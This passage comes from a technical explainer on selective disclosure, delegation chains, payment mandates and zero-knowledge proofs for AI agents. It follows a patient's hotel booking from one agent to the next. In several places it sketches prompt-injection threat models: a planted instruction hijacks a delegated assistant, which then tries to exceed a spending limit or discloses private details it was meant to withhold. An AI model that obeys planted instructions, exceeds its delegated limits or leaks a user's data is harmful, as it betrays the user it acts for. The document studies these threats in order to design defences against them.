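    "hash-of-birth-date-disclosure",
    "X9yH0Ajrdm1Oij4tWso9UzzKJvPoDxwmuEcO3XAdRC0",
    "hash-of-address-disclosure"
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "public-key-of-the-patients-phone" }
}
```

The phone receives the signed credential and all three disclosures. To prove her name to a hotel, it sends the credential with only the name's disclosure attached. The hotel checks the bank's signature, hashes the disclosure and finds the result among the signed hashes. If somebody had changed Möbius to Smith, the hash would match nothing and the hotel would have to reject the credential. The hotel ignores the two hashes that have no disclosure. It can't tell that one of them stands for a birth date, because the claim's name is hashed too.

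### Why each claim needs its own salt

Without salts, a hotel could guess hidden claims, just as it could guess the customer number behind a pairwise pseudonym if it knew the salt. Suppose a credential contained an unsalted hash of a spending limit, in whole dollars up to $10,000. A hotel could hash `["max_total", 1]`, then `["max_total", 2]`, and so on until one matched. It would find the patient's $900 limit on the 900th guess, and an ordinary laptop can make all 10,000 guesses in well under a second.

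Fett and colleagues recommend at least 128 random bits in each salt. The hotel would then have to search 10,000 × 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3.4 × 10⁴². At a trillion guesses per second, that would take roughly 10²³ years.

The bank must choose a new salt for every claim and give the salts only to the holder. If all the claims shared one salt, the phone would reveal it along with the name, and the recipient could again find the limit within 10,000 guesses. New salts also prevent two credentials with the same limit from containing the same hash.

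The hotel can still count the hashes. If the bank added a claim only for customers with a disability, an extra hash would reveal which customers have one. Issuers can hide the true number of claims by adding decoys, which are hashes of random numbers rather than of claims.

### Key binding

Anyone who obtains a bare SD-JWT can use it. A hotel that received the patient's credential could present it to another hotel as its own customer's. Key binding prevents this if the verifier insists on it. For each presentation, the phone uses the private key that matches `cnf` to sign a short key-binding token. The token names the recipient and contains the time, a one-time number and a value called `sd_hash`:

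sd_hash = SHA-256(signed credential ~ disclosure 1 ~ … ~ disclosure n ~)

The key-binding token includes a hash of the disclosures the phone sends, so nobody can add or remove one in transit without being detected. A hotel must decide beforehand whether it requires key binding. If it accepted credentials both with and without the token, a thief could present a stolen credential without it.

This protection makes delegation harder. Only the phone can sign the key-binding token, but the hotel's request comes from company B's travel agent. The patient could give B a copy of her private key, but then B could do anything she can.

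### Turning the key-binding token into a new credential

In *Delegate SD-JWT*, Oliver (2026), who works at Google, proposes a way to delegate authority without sharing a key, with AI agents in mind. An agent could prove to a merchant that the user authorized a purchase there without revealing which other merchants she would have accepted.

In this design, the phone's key-binding token is itself an SD-JWT. Its delegate payload contains new claims, any of which the phone can salt and hash as the bank did, and a `cnf` claim with the next agent's public key. The phone is therefore both the holder of the bank's credential and the issuer of a new one. The agent can delegate to another agent in the same way, and the last agent in the chain signs an ordinary key-binding token.

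For the patient's trip, the chain has two delegations, from her phone to A's assistant and from A's assistant to B's travel agent. B then presents the whole chain to C, which checks it as follows:

1. C splits the chain into its parts and verifies the bank's credential with the bank's public key. It reads the phone's key from `cnf`.
2. C verifies the phone's delegation with the phone's key, confirms that a hash inside it matches the bank's credential, and checks that B has revealed exactly one delegate payload. It reads the key of A's assistant from that payload.
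3. C verifies A's delegation to B in the same way, using the assistant's key, and reads B's key from it.
4. C verifies B's key-binding token with B's key, and checks the recipient, the time, the one-time number and the hash.
5. C passes the verified claims to its booking software.

Step 2 needs the hash as well as the signature. Suppose the phone uses the same key for the patient's private credential and a credential from her employer. A dishonest assistant could attach her private delegation to the employer's credential, and every signature would still verify. The hash would expose the switch because it matches only the credential the phone was using when it signed the delegation.

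The last step matters just as much, because Oliver has no rule that limits must shrink along the chain. If A's assistant wrote $2,000 into its delegation, all the signatures would still be valid. The format gives C authentic evidence for a root-anchored ceiling, but C's software has to apply it by calculating min($900, $600) and refusing anything above $600.

### What the hotel agent sees after two hops

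Suppose the phone withholds all the bank's hidden claims, and A's assistant leaves out the reason for the trip before it delegates to B. A also replaces the condition that rooms be within a mile of the clinic with a list of ten permitted hotels, each a separate hidden entry. B reveals only C's entry.

| Part of the chain | Who signed it | What C can read | What stays hidden from C |
|---|---|---|---|
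| Credential | The patient's bank | The bank, the expiry time, the phone's public key | Her name, birth date and address |
| Delegation to A's assistant | The patient's phone | At most $900, refundable, the assistant's public key | The trip to the cancer clinic |
| Delegation to B's agent | A's assistant | At most $600, C is a permitted hotel, B's public key | The other nine hotels |
| Key-binding token | B's agent | C's address, the time, the one-time number | Nothing |

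C can now reject the $2,000 suite without learning the patient's name or illness. It also doesn't have to trust A about her $900 limit, because her phone signed it. If a planted instruction took over A's assistant, the assistant could misuse the $900 but not raise the limit. The HDP protocol, by contrast, required C to receive her identifier and the sentence about the clinic before it could verify anything.

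B learns more than C, because B needs the names of all ten hotels to ask them for prices. If the hotels are all near a cancer clinic, B can guess why she is travelling.

A credential's visible issuer can also reveal information about its holder. Fett and colleagues give the example of a cancer research institute that issues only credentials with cancer registry data, so holding one marks a person as a cancer patient. A bank with millions of customers is much safer for this patient as an issuer than a patients' association is.

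### The choice between `sd_hash` and `issuer_jwt_hash`

If the phone includes `sd_hash` when it delegates, its signature covers both the bank's credential and the disclosures sent with it, so every later recipient must receive exactly those disclosures. If the phone includes `issuer_jwt_hash` instead, its signature covers only the credential, and A or B may later withhold any of the bank's claims.

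Only one of the ten hotels, C, needs the patient's name. With `sd_hash`, the phone must reveal the name to all ten or to none. With `issuer_jwt_hash`, the phone can give B the name's disclosure, and B can show it only to C. But B then knows the name and could show it to the other nine. It would be safer for the phone to send the name directly to C, outside the chain.

A's assistant has the same choice about the phone's claims. For the trip in the table, it can use `sd_hash`, because it has already removed the reason and B should pass on everything that is left.

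Letting an agent withhold claims is dangerous when a claim is a restriction. Suppose the phone had made "refundable" a hidden claim and A had used `issuer_jwt_hash`. B could leave the claim out and book a cheaper, non-refundable room, and C would see a valid chain with no such condition. Fett and colleagues forbid issuers from hiding anything critical to a credential's validity, and they require verifiers to reject a credential that lacks a claim they need. C can require a spending limit, since every grant should have one, but it can't require an unusual condition it doesn't know about. Oliver therefore suggests writing limits on delegation as visible claims.

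Permissions are safe to hide, because an agent that withholds one can only reduce its own authority. This is why the list of hotels works, and it suggests a way to conceal the spending limit, although neither specification proposes it. The phone could sign a list of permitted amounts from $50 to $900, in steps of $50, and hide each entry separately. A's assistant would limit B to $600 by giving it only the entries up to that amount, and would use `issuer_jwt_hash` so that B could choose which to reveal. For a $430 room, B would reveal the $450 entry. C would learn that the patient may spend at least $450, but not that she might pay $600 or $900.

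The list would have 18 entries, and C could multiply 18 by $50 to estimate the limit, so the phone would have to add decoys. The steps also reveal the limit only roughly. Proving only that $430 is within the limit requires a zero-knowledge proof.

### Signatures and keys as identifiers

The chain leaves out the patient's name, but C can track her almost as easily without it, because the bank's signature, the hashes and the phone's public key are the same each time the phone uses the credential. If the patient books a room every three weeks, C can recognize her by the key alone. Unlike a pairwise pseudonym, the key is also the same at every hotel, so C and a competitor could compare records. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is possible even when the holder reveals no hidden claims, and warn that users may not expect it.

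One remedy is to issue credentials in batches. The bank gives the phone many copies with the same claims, and the phone uses a different one for each hotel or each visit. Every copy needs its own salts and phone key. The bank must also round or randomize the issue and expiry times, because an exact time such as 14:03:27 could be enough to recognize a credential.

The table shows what batches achieve, provided that the claims the phone reveals do not identify the patient.

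| Who tries to link the patient's requests | One reused credential | A new credential each time |
|---|---|---|
| One hotel, across two visits | Can link them | Cannot link them |
| Two hotels that compare records | Can link them | Cannot link them |
| The bank, without help from a hotel | Cannot see them | Cannot see them |
| The bank, with a hotel's records | Can identify her | Can still identify her |

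Issuing credentials in batches doesn't stop the bank from identifying her, because it knows which copies it gave to whom, and the hotel receives the bank's own signature. If the two cooperate, or a court orders them to, they can look her up. Fett and colleagues add that a large issuer could pressure verifiers into reporting back. If the issuer were a big assistant company that a hotel depends on for bookings, the hotel might find such a request hard to refuse. Preventing the issuer from recognizing the credential requires a different kind of signature, which the holder can present in a changed form.

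### The cost of single-use credentials

Delegation multiplies the number of signatures a batch requires, because one repeated signature anywhere in the chain is enough to link two requests. Suppose B asks ten hotels for a price. With one reusable chain, the bank, the phone and A's assistant each sign once, and B signs a key-binding token for each hotel, for a total of 13 signatures. To prevent the hotels from linking the requests, every part of the chain has to be new for each hotel, which takes 40 signatures. A trip every three weeks is about 17 trips a year, which would require 170 bank credentials, each with its own key on the patient's phone.

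This takes little computing power. It is harder to store the keys securely, get new credentials before the old ones run out, and cancel all the unused copies if she loses her phone. If the phone fetches credentials only when it needs them, the bank can also tell roughly when she is planning a trip.

Some phones ask for a fingerprint each time they sign, so Oliver's draft lets the phone cover several delegate payloads with a single signature. The patient could then approve ten delegations with one touch, but the same signature would appear in all ten chains, and the hotels could use it to link them. To keep the requests unlinkable, the phone would have to sign ten times after one approval, if its hardware allows that.

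The companies' keys need less care. If A's assistant uses one key for all of A's customers, the key shows only that the request came through A, but a separate key for each customer would identify that customer, as a customer number does.

The privacy section of Oliver's draft is a single sentence stating that the privacy considerations of RFC 9901 also apply. Those considerations are thorough, but they concern a holder who shows one issuer's credential to a verifier. They don't address a chain that reveals every agent's key to the hotel, or an intermediate agent that receives disclosures it doesn't need.

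The advice on storage does apply here. Fett and colleagues recommend that verifiers delete the credential and its disclosures after checking them and keep only the result. Leaking signed data is worse than leaking an ordinary database entry because anyone can verify signed data. If A stored the signed line about the cancer clinic and a thief stole it, the patient could hardly deny that it was genuine.

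### The state of the draft

Oliver's proposal is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed. The first version, dated April 21, 2026, was still the only one in mid-July, and it expires on October 23 unless a new version replaces it. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain of key-bound tokens for OAuth, but it is a separate proposal, not a successor.

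The draft is also inconsistent about the type of a delegation token, which it gives as `kb+sd-jwt` where it defines the format and as `kb-sd-jwt` where it explains verification. Two careful developers could therefore build software that rejects each other's tokens. Even so, version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol already follows the draft for delegation chains, according to *What your agent platform must present*, documentation from the vendor FARIGATE.

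### Mandate chains and single-session identifiers in PAP

In *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)*, Baur (2026) tries to build privacy into the whole exchange between two agents. The June draft combines SD-JWT-style disclosures with a chain of mandates. The patient's key signs a root mandate for her assistant, which PAP calls the orchestrator, and the assistant signs narrower mandates for other agents. Each mandate contains a hash of its parent, a list of permitted actions, an expiry time and a disclosure set.

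The disclosure set lists which details an agent may share and which it must not. For the trip, A could let B share the patient's name but not her email address or telephone number. A could also mark the name as something the hotel may not keep after the session, though Baur acknowledges that this is only a contractual promise unless the hotel runs attested hardware. Agents advertise which details they require, and a marketplace can filter out those that demand more than the user permits, such as a hotel agent that insists on a telephone number. Language models may not issue mandates, authorize disclosures or sign receipts, which keeps a planted instruction from changing the grant.

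Two agents that want to deal with each other go through six phases:

1. The caller presents a single-use token for one type of action.
2. Each side creates a new key pair for this session, and they exchange identifiers based on the public keys.
3. The caller reveals the details it has chosen, which may be none.
4. The called agent carries out the action and returns the result.
5. Both sign a receipt that lists the kinds of details they shared, such as "name", but not the details themselves.
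6. They close the session and destroy its keys.

New identifiers keep a stable identifier out of the receipts, which is an improvement over a log of customer numbers. But sessions can still be linked, despite Baur's claim that the new identifiers make them cryptographically unlinkable, because other parts of the protocol bring stable identifiers back. Every mandate must repeat `principal_did`, an identifier made from the patient's own public key, and no agent may change it when delegating. If C checks the mandate chain, it sees the same identifier on every trip. The disclosures cause a similar problem because the patient typically signs them herself. C needs her public key to verify the signature, even in a session where she reveals nothing.

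C could avoid her identifier by checking only the token from the first phase. The token names a type of action, such as making a reservation, but no amount, so C couldn't detect the false claim about the $2,000 suite. It also names the agent that issued it, typically the patient's assistant. If the assistant kept the same identifier across trips, C could use that to link them instead. Every agent must carry a mandate chain that leads back to the user, but none of the messages in the six phases has a field for one.

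PAP does more to enforce narrowing than Delegate SD-JWT does, but not enough for this trip. A verifier must reject a chain if a mandate permits a type of action that its parent did not, or lasts longer than its parent. A spending limit would go in the optional `conditions` field, which this check doesn't cover, so A's assistant could raise the limit from $900 to $2,000 and still pass. The delegation rules also don't require disclosure sets to narrow, so a later mandate could permit B to share the telephone number after an earlier one prohibited it.

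Both drafts thus leave C's own software to compare the amounts. Delegate SD-JWT protects the patient's privacy better because she can use a new key for each chain, whereas PAP ties every mandate to one root key. PAP's filtering and receipts could be useful in either design.

### Agent-SD-JWT hides facts about the agent

A third draft, Agent-SD-JWT, has a similar name but a different purpose. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) applies SD-JWT to A2A's Agent Cards, which normally show an agent's full list of skills to anyone who asks. With its SD-Card format, an agent can reveal its skills, technical interfaces and provider only to callers that need them. For example, a route planner can hide its map-making skill. This protects the company that runs the agent from competitors and attackers looking for weaknesses.

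The card contains nothing about the user, so hiding parts of it does not hide the patient's name, limits or reasons. Hiding a skill could help her indirectly if B specialized in travel for cancer patients and kept that skill from the hotel. But the agent's name and description always remain visible, and such a business would probably mention its specialty in both.

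## Payment mandates that show each party a different part

Selective disclosure for agents has developed furthest in online payment. When an assistant buys something, the seller needs to know what the user agreed to buy, while the companies that move the money need to know how much she agreed to pay. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) therefore splits her authorization into two mandates and sends them to different companies. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Version 0.2 appears to be the latest. The *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which fits AP2 into the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online checkouts, still relied on version 0.2 in its August 25, 2026 edition.

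### Two mandates, open and closed

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the product, assembles the order and completes the purchase.
- The merchant sells the product and guarantees the price.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies a payment token for the purchase.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the merchant.
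- The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate.

Card payments also involve a card network, such as Mastercard, and the bank that issued the card.

The shopping agent normally runs on a language model. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface therefore must not use a language model, and companies must check mandates with deterministic software.

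The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Both use the SD-JWT format.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains the user's constraints, such as a maximum price, and a closed mandate describes the final purchase. If the user is present at checkout, she can approve the closed mandates herself. Otherwise she signs open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. Recipients then check that the purchase meets her constraints.

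### A hotel booking made while the patient is away

AP2 v0.2 doesn't specify how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another, so suppose that A's assistant books the room itself, without B's travel agent. The patient will accept a refundable room at any of ten hotels for at most $600. The purchase follows the sequence in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

1. The assistant drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the ten hotels and the rooms she would accept. The payment mandate lists the same hotels as payees and sets the $600 maximum.
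2. The trusted surface shows her both mandates. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and it signs them with her key. Both contain the assistant's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The assistant chooses a $430 room at C. C sends back a signed checkout document with the room, the dates and the price.
4. The assistant signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this booking.
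5. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the payee and the price and issues a payment token. The credential provider may share the mandates with the card network to get the token.
6. It sends the token and both checkout mandates to C, which checks that the hotel and the room are on the patient's lists.
7. C forwards the token to its payment processor. The processor checks the payment mandates inside and takes the payment, and both companies return signed receipts.

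In abridged form, the open payment mandate looks like this, with the maximum in cents and eight of the hotels left out:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 60000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "...": "hash-of-hotel-c-entry" },
                   { "...": "hash-of-hotel-d-entry" } ] },
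    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash-of-open-checkout-mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "public-key-of-the-assistant" }
}
```

If a planted instruction led the assistant to accept $2,000 for one of the listed rooms, C's check would pass, because AP2's checkout constraints cover merchants and items but not prices. The credential provider would compare $2,000 with $600 and refuse to issue a token. The purchase is therefore root-anchored even though no company checks all of it, and C doesn't need to know her limit to be sure that somebody has enforced it.

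Neither mandate has a standard field for the reason behind a purchase. HDP and AIP both require one, so AP2 is much better for the patient in this respect.

### Who sees what

The table assumes that a different company fills each role.

| Party | What it sees | What the mandates can keep from it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent (A's assistant) | The patient's request, all ten hotels, the $600 limit, the booking, every mandate and both receipts | The full card number |
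| Merchant (hotel C) | Its own booking, the list entries for C and this room, the assistant's public key and the payment token | The other nine hotels and their rooms; the $600 limit, if C can't read the token |
| Credential provider | The patient's account, C's name, the $430 price, the $600 limit and the card | The room, the dates and the other hotels |
| Card network | The same payment mandates, if the credential provider shares them | The room, the dates and the other hotels |
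| Payment processor | C's name, the price, the limit, a description of the card and hashes of the checkout documents | The room, the dates and the other hotels |

Card networks already learn from ordinary purchases which hotel a customer paid and how much. AP2 also shows them how much she would have been willing to pay, which they don't normally learn. The payment mandate has an optional `risk_data` field for signals that the trusted surface collects. AP2's *Payment Mandate* doesn't restrict what those signals may be, so a company could include the patient's location or details of her phone.

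C may also see the limit. Under UCP, the payment mandate is inside the payment token, which passes through the merchant on its way to the processor. UCP's extension doesn't require encryption that would stop C from reading the mandate. C has already signed its price by then, so it can't charge more for this booking, but it could remember the $600 limit for the patient's next visit.

The separation also depends on who fills the roles. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* allows a merchant to process its own payments, in which case C would routinely receive the limit. The shopping agent's company may also run the trusted surface and store the user's cards. A would then have the whole purchase in its own systems, including the card number, so the two mandates would hide nothing from it.

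### Showing only the entries that matter

An open mandate can reveal many details unrelated to the final purchase. If C saw all ten hotels, it could notice that they surround a cancer clinic, and it would know which hotels it was competing with for this guest. AP2 therefore requires the shopping agent to present only the disclosures the recipient needs to check the closed mandate. For this booking, the assistant reveals C's entry and the entry for the room.

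AP2 lets agents hide alternatives, such as other merchants, items and cards. This is as safe as hiding entries in the previous section's hotel list. An agent can't bypass the merchant restriction by hiding the whole list, because the check fails if no entry is visible. The trusted surface may add decoys to disguise the number of hidden entries, but AP2 doesn't require decoys.

AP2 doesn't mark the maximum price as a field that can be hidden. In the documentation's example, a mandate with a $200 maximum accompanies a $199 purchase, so everyone who checks the payment learns that the user would have paid a dollar more. In the patient's case, they would learn that the patient would have paid $170 more.

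Enforcement is a bigger weakness. AP2's *Agent Authorization* tells the agent to choose disclosures that "maximize user privacy while still providing authorization", but AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker. If a planted instruction made the assistant reveal all ten hotels to C, every signature would still verify and every constraint would pass. AP2 limits how much money a compromised agent can spend, but it relies on the agent to protect the user's privacy. Debi and Zhu's attack on an AP2 shopping agent shows that this is a practical concern.

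A developer could reduce the risk by letting ordinary software select the disclosures. Each shopping agent currently has to work out which ones a purchase requires. AP2 suggests that a future query language could let the recipient specify what it needs. This would make different companies' software easier to connect, but a merchant could ask for too much, so the user's side would still need a way to refuse.

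### How a hash connects the payment to the room

The payment companies don't see the room, but they have to know that the payment belongs to the booking the assistant approved. AP2 connects the two with a hash of C's signed checkout document:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = SHA-256(signed checkout document)

The checkout mandate contains this value as `checkout_hash`, and the payment mandate contains it as `transaction_id`. When C asks for payment, its processor compares the hash from C with the one in the payment mandate. The values would differ if somebody had attached the payment to a different booking, so the processor can detect this without reading the document.

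Like an unsalted claim, this hash would be easy to reverse if the document were guessable. Suppose C offers 20 kinds of room, 365 arrival dates and stays of one to 14 nights. That makes 20 × 365 × 14 = 102,200 possible bookings, and the $430 price rules out most of them. If the hash covered only these details, the credential provider could try every combination in less than a second, or look up the answer in a table prepared in advance. AP2 calls this a rainbow table attack.

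C's signature makes guessing harder, because the hash also covers the signature, which only C can produce. But the credential provider could request quotes from C and hash the signed replies. With Ed25519, a common signature method, C would produce the same signature each time it signed identical documents, so a quote for the patient's room could have the same hash as her booking. AP2's main specification therefore requires a method such as ECDSA, which normally uses a new random number for each signature.

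That rule doesn't always prevent repeatable signatures, because some software derives ECDSA's random number from the document itself. AP2's privacy chapter is more flexible and allows any signature method if the checkout document contains enough random data. UCP's extension calls the AP2 specification "internally inconsistent" on this point. The extension notes that UCP gives every checkout a unique identifier, so two requests for the same room never produce identical documents. The privacy chapter's rule is better because it protects the user however the merchant's signing software works.

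Even an unguessable hash hides the room from a payment company only if that company acts alone. The same hash appears in the hotel's records, so the two companies can match their records. This matching is meant for disputes, but AP2 also notes that companies could share mandates under agreements outside the protocol. A data-sharing contract between C and the card network would be enough to connect the patient's card to her room and dates.

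### The three layers of Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to give banks, merchants and card networks common evidence of what a user authorized. The FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes AP2 as the layer that communicates consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. Both have been contributed to the FIDO Alliance, which has yet to standardize them.

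In version 0.1 of the draft, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) has three layers, and each contains the public key that verifies the next. An autonomous purchase uses all three, and the agent splits the third into one part for the network and another for the merchant.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's email address, the last four card digits, the card network and her device's public key | One year |
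| 2 | The user's device | Her constraints and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3a, for the network | The agent | The final payment details, the card and the transaction identifier | Five minutes |
| 3b, for the merchant | The agent | The final checkout and its hash | Five minutes |

For the patient's booking, the network would receive the details of the $430 payment to C in layer 3a, while C would receive the room and dates in layer 3b. The transaction identifier in layer 3a must equal the checkout hash in layer 3b, as in AP2. If the patient approves the final purchase herself, no third layer is needed. Her device signs the exact checkout and payment in layer 2, which then expires after about 15 minutes.

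The short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen mandate, but they don't prevent tracking. Anyone who verifies the patient's signature on layer 2 needs the device key from layer 1, and that key stays the same for about a year. Selective disclosure can hide her email address, but hotels could still use the key to link her bookings, as with any reused SD-JWT credential.

### Whether trust costs privacy

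In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's announcement of Verifiable Intent, Fourez (2026) writes that "trust and privacy are not tradeoffs." The specifications support this claim for purchase details. A payment processor can confirm that the patient's payment matches an approved booking without seeing the room, and C can confirm that it is on her list without seeing the other nine hotels. In these cases, she gives up very little privacy for better evidence.

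The claim doesn't hold for her identity. AP2 offers two ways to show that a user approved a mandate. With a user credential, a bank or another issuer vouches for the key that signs the mandate, so C doesn't have to trust A. But in AP2's example, the merchant asks for the last four card digits, the card network and a credential identifier, which would let it recognize the user. With a trusted agent provider, A signs the mandate with its own key after the patient approves it. C then needs no credential from her, but has to trust that A obtained her approval. A merchant that wants evidence independent of the assistant's company therefore receives more information about the user. Single-use credentials would reduce this tradeoff, but neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent requires them.

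In Verifiable Intent, the agent signs both halves of the third layer. An article on the FIDO Alliance's website overlooks this when it goes further than Fourez and says that "No single participant sees the full record." AP2's shopping agent likewise creates both the open and closed mandates and, after a successful purchase, stores them with the receipt. A would therefore hold signed evidence of the ten hotels, the $600 limit and the final booking. This evidence could help the patient if C charged her for the wrong room, but it would also make a leak from A more damaging.

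A purchase also includes data outside the mandates. UCP's sample checkout request includes a full billing address alongside them, though UCP recommends sending only coarse, non-identifying context in early requests and finer details later.

There is little first-hand evidence of how these mandates work in real purchases. AP2's sample agents use mock payment providers. In March 2026, Fourez wrote that Mastercard would integrate Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, "in the coming months". The argument that the mandates protect privacy therefore rests on their design rather than on measurements of what companies receive.

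### Why payments are an easier case

Without B, the patient's booking fits AP2 well. With B in the chain, the companies have two imperfect options. B could find the room and leave A's assistant to present the mandates to C. B would then never handle her authorization, but it also couldn't complete the booking. Or B could act as the merchant, sell her the room and pay C itself. Her mandates would then go no further than B, so C would learn nothing from them, but C would be back to a caller-anchored ceiling, with only B's authority to check.

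Payments also have an unusually stable set of participants. Hotels, wallets, processors and card networks have established jobs, so a protocol designer can decide in advance which company needs to know the price and which needs to know the room. But if the patient asks her assistant to rearrange a week around her treatment, it might contact an employer, a pharmacy and a childcare service. Nobody has divided that request into standard parts or decided which recipients should see the treatment dates.

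Her limits would be harder to check, too. AP2 can compare a price with a maximum or look for an item number in a list. It has no standard constraint for a refundable rate, so the assistant would have to find the identifiers of all the refundable rooms before she signed. Developers can define new constraints, but a recipient must reject any it doesn't support, so a new constraint is useful only with merchants that have adopted it. In Verifiable Intent, amounts and approved merchants are enforceable, while descriptions such as brand and color only provide context. If the patient asked for a quiet room, C could read her request, but its software couldn't verify that the room was quiet.

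## Zero-knowledge proofs that a request is within its limits

Hotel C needs to know whether a real customer approved a refundable room at $450. With selective-disclosure credentials or payment mandates, C sees signed claims, which usually reveal something about the spending limit and include a key or signature that C can recognize next time. B's travel agent can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to convince C that a real customer approved the room at that price, without showing C any of those claims.

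### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The prover knows some secret data, and the verifier wants to know whether a statement about that data is true. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, lists three properties that the proof must have:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement.
- **Soundness:** a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.
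- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

Schnorr's protocol is one of the simplest examples. B uses it to show that it knows the secret key x behind its public key y = gˣ, in a system of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work back from y to x:

1. B picks a random number w and sends a = gʷ.
2. C replies with a random challenge, e.
3. B sends z = w + e·x.
4. C checks that gᶻ = a·yᵉ.

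B can answer an unpredictable challenge only if it knows x, and the random w masks x in the answer. C learns only that B knows x, because C could have produced the same three numbers alone by choosing z and e first and calculating a = gᶻ/yᵉ.

B usually computes the challenge itself by hashing the value a, the statement and the details of the request, such as C's address and a one-time number from C. B can then send the proof in one message, and nobody can reuse it for another request.

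### The statement about the patient's booking

For the trip, B has to prove a longer statement. The patient's bank certified her phone's key, her phone signed a grant, A narrowed the grant, and the room is within what remains:

```
    Verify(bank_key,    patient_key,              signature_0)
AND Verify(patient_key, (A_key, limit_1, terms_1), signature_1)
AND Verify(A_key,       (B_key, limit_2, terms_2), signature_2)
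AND limit_2 <= limit_1  AND  terms_2 keeps every term in terms_1
AND price   <= limit_2  AND  the offer meets terms_2
AND B knows the secret key that matches B_key
```

Here `limit_1` is $900, `limit_2` is $600 and the price is $450. For the $2,000 suite, B would have to forge a signature to make all the lines true. The proof therefore enforces a ceiling anchored at the root without showing C either limit.

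| Public inputs, which C sees | Hidden inputs, which only the prover needs |
|---|---|
| The bank's public key | The patient's key and all three signatures |
| C's offer, with its price and terms | The $900 and $600 limits |
| C's address, the time and a one-time number | The keys of A's assistant and B's agent |
| The rules that the proof checks | The other permitted hotels and any other terms |

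The proof covers every term in the signed grant, including those C can't read, as long as the rules define how to check that kind of term. Hidden restrictions therefore still apply, whereas with SD-JWT an agent could avoid a restriction by not disclosing it.

But B has to know the hidden inputs to prove anything about them. B would therefore hold the patient's public key and both limits, so in this form the proof protects her from C but not from B.

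### BBS signatures and repeat visits

An ordinary signature is the same every time the patient shows it, but a BBS signature, named after its inventors Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, lets her phone show a different version each time.

The bank has a secret key x. It combines the patient's claims into a single value K and picks a random number e. The signature is e together with S = K^(1/(x+e)). For each presentation, the phone does the following:

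1. It picks a new random number r.
2. It sends S′ = Sʳ and T = Kʳ · S′^(−e), which equals S′ˣ if the signature is genuine.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows the hidden claims, r and e behind T.

C uses the bank's public key to check that T = S′ˣ, without learning x. This requires a pairing, an operation that only certain elliptic curves support efficiently. C never sees S, and S′ is new each time, so neither C nor the bank can recognize the signature. *Multi-Holder Anonymous Credentials from BBS Signatures* (Flamini, Lee and Lysyanskaya) describes this unlinkability between presentations as a defining feature of anonymous credentials. The patient's phone could use one credential from the bank all year, whereas single-use SD-JWTs required about 170.

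A basic BBS credential covers only the first line of the statement, because the signatures by her phone and A's assistant also need hiding. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) reports that its BBS prototype lacks delegation. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) applies a variant, BBS+, to certificates that describe an AI agent. With such a certificate, an agent could prove that its trust rating exceeds a threshold without revealing the rating, but this protects the company's secrets more than the user's.

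### Range proofs and the hidden limit

To hide the $600, A's assistant can put it in a Pedersen commitment:

V = 600·G + r·H

G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, and r is a random number. V reveals nothing about the amount, because for any other amount some r would give the same V. Yet nobody can feasibly find such an r and claim later that V contained $5,000. C then subtracts its own price:

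V − 450·G = 150·G + r·H

The result is a commitment to the $150 left over, and B only has to prove that this number isn't negative. The arithmetic wraps around at a very large number, as a clock does at 12, so the difference of −$1,400 for the $2,000 suite would become a number about 76 digits long. B therefore proves that the difference fits into 32 binary digits. It can commit to each binary digit of 150 (10010110 with 24 zeros in front) and prove that each is 0 or 1.

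Gopalakrishna's digit-by-digit proof took 749 milliseconds to create and was 28.3 kilobytes long. With Bulletproofs, a more compact method, a 32-bit proof took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to check, and was 608 bytes long. In Gopalakrishna's example, a trading agent proves that a secret order amount, $7.35 million, is below a public cap of $10 million. The same subtraction also works when the limit is secret and the amount is public.

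A range proof alone doesn't show where the hidden number came from. If B could create V, it could commit to a limit of $5,000 and prove that $2,000 is below that. A must therefore sign the limit. But if A signed V directly, C could recognize V when B showed it twice. A BBS signature avoids this because B can keep the signed limit hidden, make a new commitment to it for each proof, and prove that the commitment contains the number A signed.

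C could still discover the limit if B proved whatever C asked. Suppose C quotes $500 and receives a proof, then quotes $750 and receives none. C now knows the limit is between the two, and it could find any whole-dollar limit up to $1,000 with about ten such quotes. B should therefore create a proof only for the offer it has decided to accept.

### Proofs about ordinary signatures

BBS requires banks to change how they sign. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024) attributes the slow adoption of such schemes partly to their new cryptographic assumptions and the changes they require to issuers' systems. Its scheme keeps ECDSA, the signature method that phones and many digital IDs already use, and proves in zero knowledge that the signature is valid.

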